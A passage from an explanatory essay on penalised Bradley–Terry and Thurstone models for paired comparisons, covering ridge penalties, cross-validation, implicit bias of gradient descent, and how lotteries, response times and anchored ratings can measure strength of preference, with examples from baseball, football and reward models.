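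Glickman compared three of the penalties on data from the 2025 Major League Baseball season, in which 30 teams played 162 games each, for a total of 2,430 games. Finite maximum likelihood estimates existed because even the worst team won some games. Glickman chose the strength of each penalty by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the games into ten parts, fits the model to nine of them, and checks how well it predicts the tenth, taking each part in turn. This gave δ = 1.2589 and ρ = 40. The table shows the estimates for six teams.

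| Team | No penalty | Ridge | Pseudo-games | Phantom player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Brewers | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Toronto Blue Jays | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Philadelphia Phillies | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Texas Rangers | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chicago White Sox | −0.50 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Colorado Rockies | −0.98 | −0.58 | −0.64 | −0.63 |

The selected strengths agree closely once we convert them to the same scale. By the approximations above, the pseudo-games correspond to a λ of 9.4 and the phantom player to a λ of 10. The ridge setting of 0.01 in the software's units corresponds to a λ of about 12.

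The phantom player adds 80 imaginary games against an average opponent to each team's 162 real ones, so about a third of each team's record is imaginary, and most estimates shrink by about a third. The gap between Milwaukee and Colorado falls from 1.37 to 0.89, which lowers Milwaukee's estimated chance of beating Colorado on neutral ground from 80% to 71%.

Philadelphia also ranks above Toronto under all three penalties, reversing the original order. This can happen only because teams play some opponents more often than others, since in a balanced schedule the ranking follows the number of wins.

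### Choosing the strength of the penalty

An analyst can set the strength of the penalty or prior by judgement, using Glickman's question about a second win or deciding how many imaginary games the real ones should have to outweigh. Cross-validation chooses the strength from the data, but Glickman warns that small or highly one-sided data sets may contain too little information for a stable choice. The held-out data should match the purpose, so an analyst who wants to predict results for new competitors should hold out all the games of some competitors. Standard errors that treat the selected strength as known in advance miss part of the uncertainty. Repeating the whole procedure, including the selection, on resampled data accounts for it.

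A third method, empirical Bayes, estimates the spread of the utilities from the results. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, found a short formula for doing this with the Thurstone model. If teams differ greatly, a team that wins one match will probably win another. If all teams are equal, its results in two matches are unrelated. Varin and Firth therefore look at every couple of matches that share a team but have different opponents. They count the couples in which that team got the same result twice, c, and those in which it won one and lost one, d. Then

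τ = (c − d) / (c + d)

and, with s = sin(πτ/2), the estimated variance of the utilities is

variance = s / (1 − 2s)

For example, if 60% of the couples agree, τ is 0.2 and the variance is 0.81. The variance then determines the ridge penalty. For small data sets, the method adds one imaginary couple of each kind per team, which strengthens the penalty.

Varin and Firth simulated 120 tournament scenarios 1,000 times each, with 20, 40 or 60 competitors. They fitted the model to the early rounds and predicted the rest. With 20 competitors and few rounds, maximum likelihood predicted worse than a naive forecast that ignored who was playing. Firth's penalty improved the predictions, but they were sometimes still worse than the naive forecast. The ridge penalty with this choice of strength predicted best throughout. Choosing the strength by cross-validation gave almost identical predictions but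 required refitting the model many times. The results barely changed when a few competitors were much stronger or weaker than a normal distribution would suggest.

They then applied the method to 10,640 matches from 28 seasons of English Premier League football, extending it to account for draws and home advantage. After 10 or 15 weeks of a season, maximum likelihood very often predicted the remaining matches worse than the long-run frequencies of 46% home wins, 25% draws and 29% away wins. Firth's penalty gave better predictions than maximum likelihood in every season, and the ridge penalty usually did better than both, by the widest margin early in the season. These results are strong evidence for the statisticians' case because the predictions were tested on matches that were not used in the fit.

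*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model to data that never have a finite maximum likelihood estimate. A language model writes five solutions to a problem, then judges four pairs that link all five without forming a loop, so the judgements can't conflict. The researchers add a ridge penalty with λ = 1/(2C), which is equivalent to a normal prior with variance C. They repeat this with different pairs and measure how evenly the model's preference is spread over the solutions and how much the ranking changes. They use both measures to identify questions that the model answers unreliably.

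Performance was worse with C below 1 and stable from 1 upwards, so they set it to 1. A calculation suggests why a strong penalty, meaning a small C, worsens performance. If there are only two solutions and one has beaten the other once, its predicted chance of winning again is 89% with C at 10 and 66% with C at 1, but only 52% with C at 0.1, where the judgements hardly affect the fit. Because performance is stable from 1 upwards, this application doesn't need a precise value of C, but the test also can't show which value is right.

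Chaudhury and colleagues also checked whether the penalty and the rest of the procedure could have produced their results without real preferences. They replaced the judgements on an arithmetic benchmark with random ones. The first measure's average score at identifying unreliable answers fell from 0.89 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the useful information therefore came from the judgements.

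### Finding the best options

Some applications need only a list of the best K options out of n. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, prove that the ridge penalty works well for this purpose under the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that chance decides which pairs meet, that each of those pairs meets equally often, and that the utilities stay within a fixed range. Let Δ be the difference in strength between the last option on the list and the first one off it, as a fraction of the greatest strength. The ridge estimate then almost certainly identifies the exact list if the total number of comparisons is at least

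constant × n log n / Δ²

Earlier work had shown that no method can succeed with fewer comparisons by more than a constant factor. The theorem uses a penalty whose weight relative to the data shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the fitted utilities also converge to the true ones.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, later proved that maximum likelihood without a penalty is also optimal under similar assumptions. Earlier proofs had included a penalty mainly because the likelihood can be nearly flat when utilities are extreme, which makes the errors hard to control. Chen, Gao and Zhang also give the constant. Suppose a researcher wants the best 50 of 200 options, each option takes part in about 1,000 comparisons, and all the utilities are close together. The 50th option's utility must then be about 0.38 higher than the 51st's, which means it would win 59% of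 the comparisons between the two.

A penalty is therefore safe but unnecessary in this setting. Both theorems concern large numbers of options and assume that utilities lie within a fixed range, which keeps every choice probability away from 0 and 1 and so excludes deterministic comparisons. The error bounds grow exponentially as the range widens. Fang and colleagues add that random pairing is often unrealistic because comparisons in real networks tend to cluster.

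### Noisy choices and deterministic ones

The case for a penalty is strongest when preferences are noisy and the only problem with the data is that they are sparse. An infinite estimate then arises by chance, and more answers would remove it. Until then, the penalty improves predictions, and the analyst can use results for other options to set its strength. Its influence fades as answers accumulate. With the holidaymaker's 100 answers per pair, a ridge penalty with λ = 0.5 changes the fitted utilities only from 0, 0.99 and 2.97 to 0, 0.96 and 2.85.

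Methods that learn the penalty's strength from the data fail when choices are deterministic. Suppose someone compares every pair of options once, with perfect consistency. Among any three options, the best wins both comparisons, the worst loses both, and the middle one wins one and loses one. Exactly two thirds of Varin and Firth's couples therefore agree, so τ is one third, however many options there are. The formula gives an infinite variance at that value, and the penalty disappears.

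The adjustment for small data sets restores a finite answer, but the estimated variance is 0.27 for three options and about 10 for ten. This difference comes entirely from the number of options and the imaginary couples. Cross-validation fails in a similar way. If someone always takes £30 over £20 and £20 over £10, and answers each question many times, a weaker penalty always predicts the held-out answers better, so cross-validation selects the weakest penalty the analyst allows. For highly one-sided data, Glickman suggests relying on expert judgement or a prior specified in advance, so the scale of the utilities also has to come from the analyst.

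## What a penalty adds that the choices did not say

People who share a ranking and always choose the option they rank higher give identical answers to every question. One person may find £20 only slightly better than £10, while another badly needs the extra money, but both take the £20 every time. Any fitting procedure that uses only the answers must therefore give both people the same utilities, with or without a penalty. The ranking in the result comes from the person, but the scale and spacing depend on the penalty, the number of questions and the list of options, and we can work out how much each contributes.

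### A scale set by the number of questions

Take one pair of options and m answers that all favour the same one. As with the player who won five games in a row, the ridge penalty puts the two utilities at d/2 and −d/2, so the quantity to maximise is

m log F(d) − λd²/2

and setting its derivative to zero gives

m·F(−d) = λd

The left side measures how strongly the answers push the gap wider, and the right side measures how strongly the penalty pushes it narrower. The table gives the solutions for the logistic curve.

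| Unanimous answers | Gap with λ = 1 | Gap with λ = 0.1 | Gap with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.82 | 4.67 |
| 50 | 2.82 | 4.67 | 6.62 |
| 500 | 4.67 | 6.62 | 8.66 |

The gap depends only on the ratio of m to λ, so asking ten times as many questions has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, which is to add about 2 to the gap. Strength of preference does not appear in the equation. Suppose a researcher asks someone 500 times whether they would rather have £11 or £10, and five times whether they would rather have a holiday or a pen. With λ at 0.1, the estimated gap is 6.62 between £11 and £10, but only 2.82 between the holiday and the pen.

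Some of this growth is justified, because a long run of unanimous answers rules out small gaps. But an estimate of a real quantity should converge as answers accumulate, and this one grows without limit.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines the penalised fit using the proportion of wins in each pair instead of the number. For a single pair, this has the same effect as dividing the log-likelihood by m, and the equation becomes F(−d) = λd. With λ = 0.02, the gap is 2.82 whether there are five answers or five million. This convention hides the problem, because the estimate looks stable even though its value depends only on the analyst's choice of λ.

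### Equal steps, whatever the preferences

Now suppose that someone ranks n options with perfect consistency, and that the researcher asks about each pair m times. If w_i is the number of times that option i wins, the ridge estimate satisfies

w_i − m Σ_{j≠i} F(u_i − u_j) = 2λu_i

A very strong penalty squeezes the utilities together until every F is close to one half. The equation then reduces to

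u_i ≈ (w_i − m(n − 1)/2) / 2λ

Each utility is therefore a count of wins, shifted and rescaled. The worst option has no wins, the next has m, the one after that has 2m, and so on, so the utilities rise in equal steps. Counting wins is a good way to find the best option. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), even when answers are noisy, the response with the largest share of wins gets closer in value to the true best as the number of responses grows. But a consistent ranking always produces counts that rise in equal steps, so the counts contain no information about how far apart the options are in value.

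A very weak penalty leads to the same spacing for a different reason. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that as λ approaches zero, the relative spacing of the estimates approaches the *maximum-margin* solution. Among all sets of utilities with the same sum of squares, this is the one whose smallest gap between a winner and a loser is largest. Their proof relies on how quickly the loss falls as gaps widen. On the logistic curve, shrinking a large gap t by a fraction ε multiplies its loss by about e^(εt), which grows without limit as t grows. The smallest gap therefore dominates the loss at large scales, so the best fit makes this gap as wide as possible.

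For a ranking, we can find this solution by requiring every winner to be at least 1 above every option it beats, and then making the sum of squares as small as possible. If the utilities sum to zero,

Σ u_i² = (1/n) Σ_{i<j} (u_i − u_j)²

Options k places apart in the ranking must differ in utility by at least k. Equal steps of 1 reduce all these differences to their minimum at once, so they give the smallest sum of squares.

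Between the two extremes, the gaps are equal for three options and nearly equal for four. For example, with one answer per pair and λ at 0.1, the gaps for four options are 1.20, 1.10 and 1.20. The middle gap is slightly narrower because of its position in the ranking, and it would be narrower for anyone.

### More options, different distances

Equal steps make the distance between two options depend on what else is on the list. If the list contains only A, B and C, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. If the researcher adds two options that the person ranks between A and B, there are three steps from A to B and still one from B to C. The ratio of the two gaps rises from 1 to 3, although the person's preferences haven't changed. The ratio reaches 3 when the penalty is very strong or very weak. With λ at 0.1 and one answer per pair, it reaches 2.8.

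The analyst can change the estimated utility of money by choosing which sums to list. With a list of £10, £20 and £30, going from £20 to £30 appears to be worth as much as going from £10 to £20. Adding £23 and £26 to the list makes it appear worth three times as much, and adding £13 and £16 instead makes it appear worth a third as much. The same person could easily appear to have a utility that rises in a straight line with money when the list is £10, £20, £30 and £40, and one that rises with the logarithm of money when the list is £1, £10, £100 and £1,000.

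Extra options do provide evidence about distance in one situation, when the options are a random sample from a population whose utilities follow a normal distribution. Finding two options between A and B then suggests that A and B are far apart, since options that are close together are unlikely to have others between them. The average utilities in a ranked sample of three are 0.85, 0 and −0.85 standard deviations, and in a sample of five they are 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16. The ratio of the two gaps really should therefore rise from 1 to about 2.5. The argument fails when the researcher chooses the options, as with the sums of money.

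### The same drift without a penalty

Leaving out the penalty doesn't avoid the problem if the analyst fits the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the estimates a small step in the direction that improves the fit fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied what happens when some set of weights predicts every outcome correctly. They prove that after t steps the weights are

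w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded. The overall size grows without limit, but the relative sizes of the weights converge to those of the maximum-margin solution, wherever the procedure started. In a model with one utility per option, a consistent and complete ranking therefore ends up with equal steps again.

The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the limiting direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late stage of training as growth in size with a slow rotation.

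Suppose the utilities of A, B and C start with gaps of 9 and 1, the answers follow the ranking, and each training step equals the gradient. The gaps are about 7.0 and 5.3 after 100 steps, and about 7.3 and 7.2 after 1,000. If 9 and 1 were the person's true gaps, training would have replaced a correct spacing with an arbitrary one.

The fitted spacing can depend on the fitting method the software uses as well as on the list of options. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, did not converge to the maximum-margin solution in an example where ordinary gradient descent did.

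With a neural network, the theory applies to the network's internal weights, so it doesn't guarantee evenly spaced utilities. They appeared anyway in an informal experiment published online, in which a small network was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons between items in a fixed order. After 20,000 training steps, the loss was close to zero and the utilities rose by nearly the same amount from each item to the next. The training data contained only the order, so the even spacing must have come from the network and the training method.

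The experimenter then made 10% of the choices random, and the network still recovered the right order. Random answers also make the best fit finite, but its scale reflects the errors, as it did for the person who sometimes pressed the wrong button. If a tenth of the answers about A, B and C are decided by coin toss, 5% of the answers on each pair are wrong, and the best fit without a penalty places neighbouring options 2.31 apart.

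In a third version, the preferences contained loops. The network gave similar utilities to the items near a loop, and the experimenter suggested that confusion between similar options might calibrate the whole scale. This could work if people confuse options because they are close in value, as they do on the view that choice frequencies measure strength of preference, but not if errors are equally likely on every pair or never occur.

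### When a penalty changes the order

A ridge penalty can reverse the order of two options when the data are uneven, as with Philadelphia and Toronto in the baseball example. Suppose a diner has picked ramen over soup the one time they chose between them, and curry over soup 90 times out of 100.

| Ridge penalty | Ramen above soup | Curry above soup |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 2.20 |
| λ = 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
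| λ = 0.1 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.10 |

Curry overtakes ramen when λ reaches about 0.07, which corresponds to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.7. Ramen ranks first in the fit only if the analyst assumed that utilities vary more widely than that.

This reversal makes sense if the diner's choices are noisy. A dish that the diner likes no better than soup would win a single choice half the time, but would almost never win 90 out of 100. An analyst who initially considers all win probabilities equally likely would give ramen a 67% chance of beating soup next time, and curry an 89% chance.

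The same reversal is a mistake if one answer was enough to establish the person's preference. Suppose someone takes £20 over £10 the one time they are asked, and picks an £11 book token over £10 in cash 90 times out of 100. With λ at 0.1, the fitted utility of the book token is higher than that of the £20. The model gives the single answer little weight because it has no information that the person would always choose the £20.

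Sometimes only the strength of the penalty decides the order. Yan (2014), *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives an example with four options. Option 1 beat option 2 twice and lost to it once, and won its only comparison with option 4. Option 4 beat option 3 twice and lost to it once. Adding 0.1 imaginary wins in each direction to every pair ranks option 2 above option 4, but adding 0.5 ranks it below. Three of the six pairs were never compared, so the imaginary results are the only direct comparisons between them. Yan proposes adding imaginary results only to pairs that were compared. In this example, the order then stays the same for every amount Yan tried, from 0.001 to 2 wins.

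How often such reversals matter depends on how uneven the data are. In *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2021) ranked 86 journals in statistics and econometrics by treating a citation as a win for the journal cited. They shrank the estimates using a distribution of journal quality estimated from the data, which changed the top ten only by swapping the journals in third and fourth place. Ranking the journals by their average share of wins, without allowing for which journals they were compared with, changed the order far more, moving the *Annals of Probability* from third place to thirteenth.

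### Why cross-validation cannot find the scale

When someone always prefers the larger sum of money, cross-validation selects the weakest penalty the analyst allows. It does the same for any deterministic preferences if the answers that aren't held out determine the whole ranking, because the fit then predicts every held-out answer correctly. With 50 unanimous answers about one pair, lowering the smallest λ on the analyst's list from 0.01 to 0.0001 widens the fitted utility gap from 6.6 to 10.7.

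*To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows how heavily a coefficient in ordinary logistic regression can depend on the penalty, and how unstable the penalty selected by cross-validation can be. The paper constructs a data set of 100 patients with one yes-or-no risk factor. A medical event occurred in 9 of the 80 patients with the risk factor and in none of the 20 without it. Cross-validation selected the smallest of 200 penalties, one millionth, which gave a coefficient of 13.94. A penalty based on a plausible range of effects gave 1.54. When the outcome of one patient without the risk factor was changed, cross-validation selected the largest penalty, 100, and the coefficient fell to 0.06. Across 500 simulated data sets of this type, it selected the smallest penalty 42% of the time and the largest 38% of the time. Šinkovec and colleagues recommend fixing the penalty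 strength in advance for small or sparse data sets.

Cross-validation can select a larger penalty for a perfectly consistent person if the remaining answers don't determine the ranking. Suppose someone ranks A, B, C and D in that order, and the fit uses only the choices of A over B and C over D. The fit gives A and C the same high utility and B and D the same low utility, so it wrongly predicts C over B. Widening the gap increases the loss on the held-out choice of B over C, which favours a larger penalty. For gradient descent, Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin solution gets even one held-out case wrong, the held-out loss eventually grows in proportion to log t. When they trained an image-recognition network, this loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, although the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A penalty selected for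 this reason reflects which questions the researcher left out, and asking them would make the best penalty fall to zero again.

Cross-validation measures how well a model predicts which option someone prefers, not how accurately it estimates the utilities themselves. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of error. Utility functions that rank the options in the same order predict the same preferences, so held-out choices can't show which spacing between utilities is closest to the truth.

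### Assumptions behind the penalised answer

To interpret penalised utilities as strengths of preference, an analyst has to assume a known noise model. The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale of the noise to one, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit, but deterministic choices contain no observable noise to serve as the unit. The shape of the assumed noise also affects the relative sizes of the utility gaps. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that losses with heavy enough tails don't lead gradient descent to the maximum-margin solution, and Rosset and colleagues say the same of a vanishing penalty. For example, with Cauchy noise, in which very large errors are fairly common, a vanishing ridge penalty makes the outer two gaps among four options 8% wider than the middle one. With logistic noise,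 all three gaps would become equal.

The ridge penalty also needs a meaningful centre, because it pulls every utility towards zero. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that an option nobody has compared with anything stays at zero. If a list of holidays includes a week in hospital and the researcher never asks about it, its fitted utility is that of an average holiday, which is higher than the utilities of the traveller's least favourite destinations. Fageot and colleagues add a second penalty that pulls the utilities of similar options together. This gives untested options more plausible values, but the analyst has to specify which options are similar.

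The Bradley–Terry model also requires a common scale across options, and people may not pay equal attention to every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines people who notice only part of the difference in value between two options, and notice more of it in some pairs than in others. The log-odds of their choices generally don't add up across pairs, so no utilities fit exactly, and the closest Bradley–Terry model can reverse the order they would choose on careful reflection. Habits, such as a general liking for short answers or familiar formats, are harder to detect because they fit the model perfectly, and the fitted utilities include them as if they were part of the value of each answer.

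Comparisons between people need a common scale too. If two people are both perfectly consistent and answer the same questions, the penalty gives them equal utility gaps, even if one hardly cares about the outcome. If they answer different numbers of questions, the one who answers more appears to care more. Suppose an analyst adds up everyone's utilities to decide between two options, with λ at 0.1. One person who has chosen the first option 500 times contributes 6.62 in its favour. Two people who have each chosen the second option five times contribute 2.82 each, or 5.64 together, so the analyst picks the first option.

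The result also depends on which utilities the penalty applies to. If the analyst penalises the utilities of A, B and C equally, the gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C. If the analyst sets C's utility to zero and penalises only the other two, with λ at 1 and one answer per pair, A is 0.365 above B, but B is only 0.040 above C. Without a penalty, setting C's utility to zero would not affect the result.

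When utility is a weighted sum of features, a ridge penalty depends on the units of those features. A weight per penny is a hundredth of the equivalent weight per pound, so its penalty is 10,000 times smaller. Šinkovec and colleagues recommend standardising the features first, usually to a standard deviation of one, but the penalty then depends on which options are in the data.

When utilities depend on features, winning a comparison can even lower an option's utility. In an example from Fageot and colleagues, option a has a value of 1 on some feature and option b has a value of 2. If someone prefers a to b, the model gives the feature a lower weight because a has less of it, and this lowers the utility of both options. A third option without the feature keeps its utility, so a's win over b may move that option ahead of a. This can't happen when each option has its own utility.

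Finally, the analyst has to assume that the choice of menu doesn't matter, an assumption that can fail for noisy as well as deterministic preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that near-duplicates are common among responses written by language models, and that comparisons between them provide little new information. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate can still substantially change the utilities from a ridge-penalised fit. They demonstrated this by having a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance had the highest average utility before the near-duplicates were added, but descriptions of art did afterwards.

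Their remedy is to weight each option by the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other on the list, so that near-duplicates split a weight between them. In the Paris experiment, the average utilities then stayed roughly the same. The proof assumes that similar options have similar utilities, and so win about half the time against each other. That assumption fails when choices are deterministic, as when people always take £10.01 over £10.

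Adding £23 and £26 to a list of £10, £20 and £30 tripled the gap between £20 and £30 relative to the gap between £10 and £20. With a vanishing penalty, the weights leave this ratio at 3. With a very strong penalty, they reduce it to 1.6 if the possible sums run from £5 to £35. That figure assumes the analyst measures distances between sums in pounds. If the analyst uses the logarithms of the sums instead, the ratio is 0.8, and the second £10 appears to be worth less than the first.

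## The view that strength of preference needs other data

An analyst's conclusion about whether a second £10 is worth less to someone than the first can change with the penalty, the noise curve or the list of sums. Some economists and machine learning researchers conclude that no penalty can replace a measurement, and they look for data that would change if the strengths of people's preferences changed. The table lists four kinds of such data.

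| Data | What they add to a ranking | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between lotteries | Ratios of utility gaps | People value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes |
| Response times | The order of utility gaps by size | People answer faster when they perceive a larger gap |
| Ratings against two fixed standards | The mean and spread of each option's utility | The standards mean the same for every option |
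| Willingness to pay | Utility gaps in units of money | An extra pound is always worth the same |

### Choices between lotteries

Suppose two people always take the larger of two sums of money. A researcher offers each of them either £20 for certain or a lottery that pays £30 with probability p and £10 otherwise. Both take the £20 when p is close to 0 and the lottery when p is close to 1, but one switches at 55% and the other at 90%. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the utility of £20 equals the lottery's average utility at the switching point:

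u(£20) = p·u(£30) + (1 − p)·u(£10)

which rearranges to

(u(£20) − u(£10)) / (u(£30) − u(£10)) = p

If £10 has a utility of 0 and £30 a utility of 1, then £20 has a utility of 0.55 for one person and 0.90 for the other. For the first person, going from £10 to £20 adds 1.2 times as much utility as going from £20 to £30, and for the second it adds nine times as much. A ridge penalty would have made the two steps equal for both people.

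Perfectly consistent answers narrow the range quickly. If someone always takes the £20 when p is 50% and always takes the lottery when p is 100%, the utility of £20 lies in the upper half of the range. A question at 75% halves the range again, and ten questions that each halve it locate the utility of £20 to within a thousandth of the difference between the utilities of £10 and £30.

Lotteries also rule out the relabelling that ordinalists rely on. Squaring the second person's utilities of 0, 0.90 and 1 gives 0, 0.81 and 1, which predict the same choices between sure sums. But the squared utilities predict that this person would give up £20 for an 85% chance of £30, when in fact they would keep the £20. Only changes to the zero point and unit preserve all the predictions.

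The theorem behind this method requires a person's preferences to cover every pair of lotteries and to be transitive. They must also be continuous, so that some probability makes the lottery exactly as good as the middle option. Finally, they must satisfy independence, which means that someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when both lotteries otherwise give the same prize.

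People often violate independence, and many seem to treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. If the second person treats a 90% chance as though it were 70%, the utility of £20 is 0.70, and the first step is worth 2.3 times the second instead of nine times. Critics also object that the method mixes up how much people value money with how much they dislike risk. The person who switches at 90% may value the second £10 almost as much as the first, but strongly dislike taking risks. Lotteries then give the right utilities for predicting choices under risk, but not necessarily for describing how much better one sure sum is than another.

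Many everyday decisions are lotteries that nobody designed. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study yes-or-no decisions such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can make two mistakes, treating a healthy patient or failing to treat a sick one. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the doctor's preferences affect the decision only through one number:

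c = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of a missed heart attack)

Each loss is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same patient. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor treats patients with a chance above 20% and sends the others home, then c is 0.2, and the doctor regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment.

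If every test were conclusive, all doctors would treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever their value of c. Similarly, nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision cannot show how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. A traveller with symptoms and no test result would divide opinion. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c from decisions without uncertainty. With uncertainty, an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from this many decisions:

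log(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

Here p_c measures how common borderline cases are. If patients' chances of a heart attack are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an observer needs 74 decisions to be 95% sure of finding c to within 0.05. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many.

The uncertainty in this method is about the facts of the case, and the doctor can be perfectly consistent. However, the observer must know the probabilities the doctor faces and assume that the doctor minimises expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell relax the assumption that the doctor uses all the evidence. If the doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate, an observer who knows this can still find c. An observer who doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses needs further assumptions and more decisions, and the number of decisions needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

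### Response times

People generally decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this pattern instead of assumptions about noise. They point out that such assumptions can determine a study's result. In one data set on risky choices, assuming equal noise favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, but allowing unequal noise removed their advantage.

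Their main assumption is that response time always falls as the gap that the person perceives at that moment grows. Suppose someone chooses x over y with probability p, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the proportions of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. If

F_y(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) · F_x(t) for every t

then x is at least as good as y, whatever the shape of the noise, provided that the errors average zero. In other words, whatever time limit we set, the person chose x within it at least as often as y.

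The proof uses the fact that someone chooses within a given time exactly when the perceived gap exceeds a certain size. If x leads at every time limit, then gaps above any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average perceived gap therefore can't favour y. Since the errors average zero, the true gap equals this average, so it can't favour y either.

The condition prevents the mistake in the earlier example, where someone picks Amsterdam 90% of the time although Cardiff is better. That person usually perceives Amsterdam as 1 unit better, but occasionally perceives Cardiff as 29 units better, so the rare choices of Cardiff are the fast ones. Within a short enough time limit, the person chooses Cardiff several times and never chooses Amsterdam, so the condition fails and the analyst doesn't conclude that Amsterdam is better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the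 condition holds whenever the noise is symmetric, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, so an analyst loses nothing by using it if one of those models is correct.

So far this gives only a ranking. Response times can also show which of two utility gaps is larger if the noise is symmetric, even if some pairs are noisier than others. Suppose someone picks z over x 80% of the time, and call the true gap v. The perceived gap is below zero 20% of the time, so by symmetry it is above 2v another 20% of the time. Those cases are the fastest quarter (20/80) of the choices of z. The response time that separates them from the rest is therefore the time the person takes when the perceived gap is exactly 2v. In general, if p is the share of choices that go to the more frequently chosen option, the analyst compares pairs at the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for that option, and a shorter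 time there means a larger gap. Comparing average response times could give the wrong answer.

Response times can also help when choices never vary, an argument that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues credit to Ian Krajbich and colleagues. If someone chooses Cardiff over Bangkok slowly and Cardiff over Amsterdam quickly, then Bangkok is closer to Cardiff in utility and so better than Amsterdam. With sums of money, though, a slow choice of £30 over £20 might reflect the difficulty of comparing the numbers instead of the value of the money, because people also take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close.

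Response times also depend on who is answering and how long the options take to read. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same person. Within each group they sort the comparisons from fastest to slowest. They then look for utilities that reproduce this order, so that faster choices have larger gaps between winner and loser. If the gaps in a group are s_1, s_2 and so on, the probability that comparison i comes first is

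e^(s_i) / (1 + Σ e^(s_k))

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last in the ranking. It forces the winners' utilities above the losers'. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to predict choices equally well, and it estimated the sizes of the gaps better. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in them. For language model responses, they used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so these results do not show how well real response times would work.

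The method still needs a penalty. If the order of the response times is perfectly consistent with some utilities, doubling those utilities makes the order more probable, so there is again no best fit. But the order does restrict the spacing of the utilities. If someone chooses £20 over £10 faster than £30 over £20, any utilities that reproduce the order must put £20 closer to £30 than to £10. With many closely spaced options, such restrictions could determine the spacing almost completely.

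### Ratings against fixed standards

Some reward models, including one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, represent disagreement between people by estimating a mean utility r and a standard deviation s for each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise choices do not identify these two quantities. The choice probability is

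P(i chosen over j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²))

and it stays the same if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

These are the usual freedoms to choose a zero point and a unit, so the proof alone doesn't show that the spacing is arbitrary. But with three options, the choices provide only three frequencies, too few to determine the four unknown numbers that remain after the analyst fixes the zero point and the unit. People also compare only responses to the same prompt. Unless the network's structure links the prompts, each prompt has its own arbitrary unit, and a gap of 2 on one prompt may be worth less than a gap of 1 on another.

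The remedy is to ask how each response compares with two fixed standards, or *anchors*, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let τ_1 and τ_2 be the utilities of the lower and the higher standard, and q_1 and q_2 the probabilities that the response meets them. Converting these probabilities with the inverse normal curve, z = Φ⁻¹(q), gives two equations with the solution

s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2)

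r = τ_1 + s·z_1

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary responses, with "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1.

| Response | Judged at least acceptable | Judged good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
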